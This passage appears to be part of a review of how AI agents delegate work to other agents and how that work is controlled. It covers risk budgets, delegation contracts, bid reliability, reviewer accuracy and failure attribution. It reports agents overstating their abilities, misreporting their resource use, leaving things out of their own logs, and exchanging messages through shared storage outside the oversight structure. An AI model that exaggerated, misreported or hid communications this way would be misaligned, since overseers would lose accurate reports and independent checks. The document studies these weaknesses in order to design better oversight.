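If only five of the agents can act irreversibly, the risk falls from 8% to 0.5%. If the agents' failures are related, the 8% could be anything from 0.1% to 8.4%.

In *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly*, Wang (2026) proposes a budget for this risk. The company first decides how much risk of catastrophe it will accept for the whole job, say 1%. New agents start in a sandbox, where external controls make the catastrophe impossible, so they use none of this budget. When an agent requests an irreversible action, or a right that would make one possible, a separate program called a governor estimates the risk. If enough of the budget remains, the governor deducts the estimate and approves the request, a step Wang calls activation. At 0.1% per activation, the company could run all 84 agents in sandboxes and activate up to ten of them.

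Which steps count as activations depends on what the company wants to prevent. If it wants to prevent only the loss of the records, converting a copy is harmless. If it also wants to prevent a leak, giving an agent real customer data and a network connection is already an activation, because nobody can recall leaked data. Most of the 84 agents would then need either an allowance or a sandbox without a network.

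### What the harm budget guarantees

Let $H_i$ be the event that activation $i$ causes a catastrophe, $a_i$ the amount that the governor deducts for it, and $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ everything that the governor has observed before it approves the activation. Wang's theorem has two conditions:

$$P(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}) \le a_i \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_i a_i \le \delta.$$

If both always hold, the chance that any activation causes a catastrophe is at most $\delta$. This follows because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances, even when the events are dependent. The agents therefore needn't be independent, and nobody has to fix the shape or depth of the tree in advance. A manager can also pass parts of the risk budget down the tree, as with money, as long as no agent can copy its share.

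Most of the difficulty lies in the first condition, that the estimate be correct for this particular request, given everything that led to it. Wang gives an example in which half of all candidates are harmless and half have a risk of $2r$. A monitor that assigns a risk of $r$ to each candidate is right on average. But if the manager forwards only the difficult cases, and these are the risky ones, every activation has twice the estimated risk. With a 1% budget and $r = 0.1\%$, ten activations would use up the budget by the monitor's estimates, but the real risk would be about 2%. Each level of a delegation tree can repeat this selection.

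The theorem assumes the estimates are correct, and Wang doesn't claim to show how a governor could produce them. Testing for such low risks is slow. To show with 95% confidence that a type of action causes harm less than 0.1% of the time, a company would need about 3,000 independent trials without harm, under the same conditions as in real use. Errors in the estimates are also harder to notice than errors in an ordinary budget. A company can check its token budget against the provider's bill, but it can't tell from a deletion that goes well whether the risk was 0.1% or 10%.

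The guarantee also fails if an agent can escape the sandbox, if someone compromises the governor, or if the company's definition of catastrophe leaves out the harm that occurs. A retry counts as a new activation and needs a new estimate.

### When authority multiplies

Wang also studied a simpler model with no depth limit or harm budget. Each agent with authority creates $m$ candidates on average, and each candidate receives authority with probability $s$, so an agent with authority produces $\mathcal{R}_A = ms$ further agents with authority on average. Here Wang does assume that agents fail independently. The table shows the chance of at least one catastrophe anywhere in the tree. The middle figure in the last column is calculated from Wang's approximation.

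| $\mathcal{R}_A$ | Risk of 0.5% per agent | Risk of 0.001% per agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1.0 | 9.68% | about 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When $\mathcal{R}_A$, the average number of agents to which each agent passes authority, is below one, the line of agents with authority dies out, and making each agent safer makes the whole tree safer in proportion. When it is above one, the line has a good chance of continuing forever. An endless line of agents that each carry some risk will eventually cause harm, so making each agent 500 times safer hardly changes the total risk. A system can still create many agents while keeping $\mathcal{R}_A$ below one. With three candidates per agent, it stays below one as long as fewer than a third of them receive authority.

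Real delegation trees have finite depth, so this floor doesn't apply to them. In the tree of 84 tasks, every agent that divides its task gives authority to four others, but delegation ends after three levels and the total risk is 8%. A fourth level with the same branching would raise the risk to about 29%.

Wang's other test compared charging risk to a budget when an agent is activated with charging it when the agent starts. In each of 200,000 simulated jobs, a manager created several candidate agents, saw an imprecise score for each, and activated the one with the highest score. The total risk budget was 5% and each charge was 1%, so the manager could create only five candidates when charged at the start, but any number when charged at activation. Fourteen worked best, and charging at activation raised the average value of the result, after a deduction for computing, from 0.697 to 0.737,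 or almost 6%.

The advantage comes largely from the set-up, because the alternative deducts budget for candidates that never act and never returns it. Wang says these simulations don't estimate the safety of any real system, but they illustrate why a company might limit authority without limiting how many agents search for a solution.

### Limiting each decision instead

*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (Sun, 2026) sets a limit for each act of delegation. The manager chooses a delegation degree $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. At 0, the contractor only recommends an action, and at 1 it acts without review. In between, the system blends the contractor's action with a standard one. A neural network learns how much weight to give safety in each situation. Using that weight, the manager looks for the most efficient way to delegate that keeps the chance of an unsafe decision at or below $\delta$.

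The first version of Sun's paper contains no experimental results, only plans for tests in medicine, finance and education. In the medical test, a decision would count as unsafe if $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7 for a severely ill patient. Sun also presents a theorem that giving more weight to safety never makes delegation less safe, but one of the theorem's assumptions is nearly the same as its conclusion.

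Wang's budget covers the whole job, while Sun's limit applies to each decision separately. At Sun's example limit of $\delta = 5\%$, a job with 84 independent decisions, each at the limit, would contain at least one unsafe decision in almost 99% of runs. (An unsafe decision needn't lead to harm, so this isn't directly comparable with the 8% above.) Keeping the chance of any unsafe decision in the job to 1% would require a limit of about 0.012% per decision. Sun leaves for future work how the guarantees combine across several levels.

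Sun gives a formula for dividing responsibility along a chain. If the record-moving agent delegates to C with $\alpha_1 = 0.8$, and C delegates to another agent with $\alpha_2 = 0.5$, then C's share is $0.8 \times (1 - 0.5) = 0.4$ and the last agent's is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The contractors' shares add up to 0.8 here, not to one as Sun states. The remaining 0.2 belongs to the record-moving agent, which kept that part of the decision.

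A delegation degree between 0 and 1 makes sense for an investment portfolio, where a system can average two proposals. It makes less sense for the deletion, because there is no average of deleting the old copy and keeping it. The company has to choose between an agent that recommends the deletion to a person and one that carries it out.

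## Can a manager rely on a bid or a report?

A manager chooses contractors, and later decides whether the work is finished, based largely on the information they send. Smith's manager could trust this information because the nodes shared a goal, and the design assumed that they described themselves truthfully and returned usable results. An honest bid was also easy to write, since Node 42, for example, only had to list its position and its three sensors.

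A language-model agent that bids on the conversion has to predict how well it will do the job. Fradkin and Krishnan (2026), in *MarketBench*, point out that older bidding schemes work when agents can estimate their own costs accurately, whereas a language model first has to assess its own ability. It might exaggerate to win the work, or it might be mistaken.

### When bidders exaggerate

Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated a manager that chooses among ten agents with true qualities between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven agents reported their quality almost exactly, and three overstated theirs by 0.35 to 0.45. The manager awarded 100 tasks under each of three rules. Each result's quality was the agent's true quality plus a small random error. An attested score is one that someone other than the agent vouches for.

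| How the manager chooses | Average quality | Tasks won by exaggerating agents |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.68 | 25% |
| Highest self-reported score | 0.55 | 100% |
| Highest attested score | 0.95 | 0% |

Prakash calls the second result the provenance paradox. The manager chooses worse than it would at random, even though it has more information than a random choice requires.

The exaggeration has to be large for this to happen. An agent that adds $d$ to its score wins only if its claim is at least as high as the best honest one, so

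$$q_{winner} \ge q_{best} - d,$$

where $q_{best}$ is the quality of the best honest agent. With $q_{best} = 0.95$ and $d = 0.40$, the winner's quality could be as low as 0.55. With $d = 0.15$ it would be at least 0.80, which is still better than a random choice. Prakash's own variations fit this pattern. In 36 combinations of pool size, share of exaggerating agents and degree of exaggeration, self-reports did worse than chance in only ten, mostly where at least 30% of the agents exaggerated by a medium or large amount. Prakash's conclusion that the paradox will affect any system that relies on unverified quality claims is therefore too strong.

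The 0.95 for attested scores follows from the set-up, because the simulated manager received the true values, so it measures the value of perfect information. A real attestation may be out of date or concern a different skill.

Prakash also ran a small test with real models: Claude Sonnet, Claude Haiku, and a second Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. The restricted Haiku's bids listed the highest quality, so it won every task. Its answers averaged 8.90 out of 10 on ten reasoning tasks. Attested choice, which always picked Sonnet, averaged 9.30, the same as random choice. Ten tasks are too few to say much about a difference of 0.4, and the judge was also Sonnet.

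### Delegation contracts

Prakash proposes labeling each quality score with its source, which can be the agent itself, measurements from earlier jobs, a trusted third party or an external benchmark. A manager can then ignore the self-reported scores. Each award can also include a delegation contract that states the objective, the success criteria, the deadline and limits on tokens, money and further delegation. The contract also specifies whether, if the contractor breaks a limit, the manager's software rejects the result ("fail closed") or accepts it and logs the violation ("fail open").

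In Prakash's example, a contractor with a limit of 6,000 tokens uses 8,200. The software rejects the contractor's summary but keeps the text in case the manager wants it. By then, the contractor has already used the tokens. The software checks only the budget and the deadline, and a contractor can misreport its consumption. No program can test the success criteria, which are ordinary sentences, and nothing enforces the limit on further delegation. Prakash acknowledges these gaps and presents the contract as a statement of policy that makes delegation auditable. If the converter's contract said "do not touch the old copy" and the converter deleted it, the company could prove the breach but would still have lost the records.

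Prakash makes a more modest addition that may be more useful in practice by sorting failures into seven types. A manager can then try again after a lost connection, but look for another contractor if the first one can't do the task.

### Bidders that misjudge themselves

A company could charge contractors a penalty for failed work, much as they pay one for withdrawing under levelled commitment. This would deter contractors from making claims they know are false, but it would do less to prevent false claims they believe.

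Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering language models nine coding contracts in a row. The models could decline a contract, but if they accepted it, they earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. Each model could do about half of the tasks, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour after failures, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline about half of the contracts and made money, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates of success, but those estimates were too high.

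The size of the error depends heavily on the tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan asked models to estimate their chance of success on 93 bug repairs from SWE-bench Lite. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did the same with 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. The table gives the average estimate before any work began and the actual success rate.

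| Model | Easier repairs | Harder repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77%, actually 81% | 64%, actually 27% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93%, actually 81% | 99%, actually 22% |
| GPT-5.2 (Codex version for harder repairs) | 63%, actually 81% | 70%, actually 35% |

The two tests gave the models different information and tools, so the comparison is rough. Even so, on the harder repairs Claude's success rate was 54 percentage points lower but its confidence only 13 points lower, and the other two models were more confident. A manager therefore can't correct such estimates by subtracting a fixed amount.

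Newer models still overestimate their chance of success. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) found in *Blind Spots* that GLM-5.2, a strong open-weight model, overestimated its success rate on command-line tasks by 13 to 15 percentage points, and two small models overestimated theirs by 22 to 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and the small Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none. If these estimates had been bids, a manager would have had no reason to prefer either model, except perhaps Qwen's lower price.

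### What misjudgement does to an auction

Fradkin and Krishnan turned the estimates into bids. If an agent expects to succeed with probability $p$, its work costs $c$, and it must pay a $2 penalty for failure, the lowest payment for success at which it breaks even is

$$b = \frac{c + 2(1 - p)}{p}.$$

Each model bid alone against a secret maximum price, drawn at random between $0 and $1. For these repairs $c$ is small. The formula gives a bid of about 15 cents at Gemini's average confidence and about $1.16 at GPT-5.2's, which can never win. Each model succeeded on 81% of the repairs, which would justify a bid of about 48 cents. In the simulation, where confidence varied from task to task, Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

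Overconfidence also earned Gemini the most money, about 30 cents per task, because the repairs were easy enough that it usually succeeded anyway. On the harder set, the same confidence would have led mostly to penalties. The models were also poor at predicting how many tokens they would use. Gemini expected to use about 1,800 per repair and used about 56,000.

Managers can correct bids using the bidders' past results, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends. In *Agora*, Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026) built an auction that does this. If a bidder has succeeded on only 60% of the past tasks for which it claimed a 90% chance of success, the auction treats its next 90% claim on a similar task as roughly 60%. It then subtracts a term for cost and awards the task to the bidder with the highest score.

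With two models to choose from, Agora answered 71.9% of 2,000 exam questions correctly, compared with 68.1% for the stronger model alone. Some of the gain came from dividing the questions into steps. On scientific programming, Agora scored 44.4% and the stronger model 44.2%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the correction didn't transfer to scientific programming because it was based on competitive programming. The record-moving agent would have the same difficulty if none of its bidders had ever converted this provider's files. A dishonest bidder could also escape a bad track record by returning under a new name, unless someone verifies its identity.

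### What a report leaves out

Suppose the agent that checks the new copy reports "all records match". The record-moving agent can't tell from this report alone whether the checker compared two million records or only the first thousand. It also can't see what the checker tried and abandoned, what it was unsure about, or what else it changed.

Lan and colleagues tried to make up for this in their research system by requiring subagents to cite a source for every important conclusion. The main agent can then open the source and see whether it supports the claim. It has to check at least sometimes, because models invent citations. Lan and colleagues had to remove examples with nonexistent sources from their training data. But every source the main agent opens uses some of the context window space that delegation was supposed to save. In place of a citation, the checker could report the exact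 database query it ran and the totals the query returned.

Later agents may also pass on a weak report with more confidence than it deserves. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents estimating a probability. The later agents didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence, and the chain returned a confident estimate.

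In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) sort failures into three broad groups: faulty specifications or system design, agents that misunderstand or work against each other, and inadequate checking. They identified 14 specific kinds of failure by closely reading 150 execution records, then used a language model to help classify more than 1,600 records from seven systems. Many of the systems' verifiers checked only superficially. When they added a check against the overall goal to one system, its results improved by 15.6%.

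*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, lists four kinds of error in handovers: missing data, references that change their meaning, corrupted information, and a recipient that lacks the necessary ability. All four could occur between the exporter and the converter. "The file", for instance, might mean $R$ to one agent and half $A$ to the other. Such lists are useful for deciding what to look for, but less useful for judging how dangerous each fault is. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), for example, covers only conversations that ended in a wrong result, so it can't show how often the same faults occur in successful ones.

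### Judging the result itself

A manager could ignore the report and inspect the work. Kaddour and colleagues gave the finished repair to a reviewing agent that used the same model as the repairer and could explore the changed code but not run tests. The reviewers overestimated how often the repairs succeeded. With GPT-5.2-Codex, their average estimate was 73%, while the true rate was 35%. The estimate was 77% and the true rate 22% with Gemini, and 61% and 27% with Claude.

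The reviewers were also barely better than chance at telling good repairs from bad ones. Given one successful and one failed repair, they would rate the successful one higher 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same models did slightly better before any work had begun, at 53% to 64%, though the differences are within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible result makes the reviewer less critical. In one case, the agent that saw only the task estimated a 45% chance of success because an important detail was hard to find out. The reviewer saw a tidy-looking repair and estimated 82%, but the repair failed.

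A full record of the work helps somewhat more. Suvarna and colleagues gave models the complete records of Qwen3.5-9B's 32 attempts at each task and had them pick the attempt most likely to have succeeded. On the easier of two test sets, a random pick was right 42% of the time. The small models reached about 55% and GLM-5.2 reached 65%. A perfect judge would have reached 85%, because some tasks had no successful attempt.

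### Finding the agent responsible

When the whole job fails, the manager needs to know which contractor to replace or which step to repeat. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems and had three experts identify the decisive error in each. The decisive error is the earliest one that, if corrected and the later steps adjusted accordingly, would have turned the failure into a success.

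This rule settles disputes but may not identify the agent a manager wants to know about. Suppose the converter misreads the dates and the checker approves them. Correcting either mistake would have saved the job, and the rule identifies the converter. The company might be more worried about the checker, which could approve other bad work.

Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o look for the decisive errors by reading a whole log at once, going through it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing the half it judged to contain the error. Reading the whole log was best for finding the agent that made the error (53.5% correct), while going step by step was best for finding the exact step (14.2%). Random guesses found the right agent in 12% to 29% of cases, depending on the type of system, and the right step in 4% to 19%. In logs of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the exact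 step.

The methods were better at finding patterns across many failures of the same system, and all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. This is useful to a company that moves records every week, but not to one that moves them only once.

These results are from GPT-4o. Current models may do better, although the reasoning models available in early 2025 did not consistently improve on it. Researchers have since developed more specialised methods. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) mentions a small model trained on logs with deliberately inserted faults, and methods that reason about what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. According to the paper, these methods rely mainly on execution records and don't explicitly account for which agents communicate with which.

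### Messages outside the tree of contracts

The tree of contracts shows who gave work to whom, but not necessarily who influenced whom. Smith let related contractors exchange data directly, but their contracts listed these connections. Agents that share a folder or a database can affect each other without a contract between them. They could also leave each other messages there, and a manager that looked only at the contracts wouldn't find out.

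Communication of this kind undermines checks that look independent. If the checker gets its expected totals from the converter, the totals will match even when half the customers are missing. The record-moving agent would see two separate contractors that agree. If it later had to find the source of the error, it would see no reason in the tree of contracts to look for a connection between the two.

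### The price of checks and logs

Independent checks can reduce all of these problems, but they cost money and catch only some of the errors. Kaddour and colleagues had reviewers search for bugs instead of judging whether a repair was correct. This lowered the average estimates to between 47% and 62%, which was still 20 to 40 points too high. The bug search cost $0.52 per repair, compared with $0.23 for an ordinary review. For a tree of 84 tasks, that would be about $44 instead of $19. With GPT-5.2-Codex, the bug search lowered the estimates for good and bad repairs by about the same amount, so the company could have achieved as much by subtracting a fixed amount from the ordinary estimates.

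Consulting more models isn't a reliable solution either. In 87% of cases, the three models agreed before work began on whether a repair would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

A check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion often takes less work. An ordinary program with read access to both databases can test whether every customer number appears in each, regardless of what the converter and the checker reported. But some questions, such as whether a summary is fair, have no exact test.

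Logs help only if the software around the agents writes them, since an agent could leave things out of its own account. Searching them also takes a lot of time or computation. Zhang and colleagues' three experts needed 84 hours for 184 failures, about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first judgements. Automatic methods used between 17,000 and 149,000 tokens per failure on average. To reveal communication outside the tree, a log must also cover file access and tool calls, which makes it longer, and the automatic methods do worst on long logs. In the record move, such a log might contain another copy of the customers' data, which the company would then have to protect and eventually delete.
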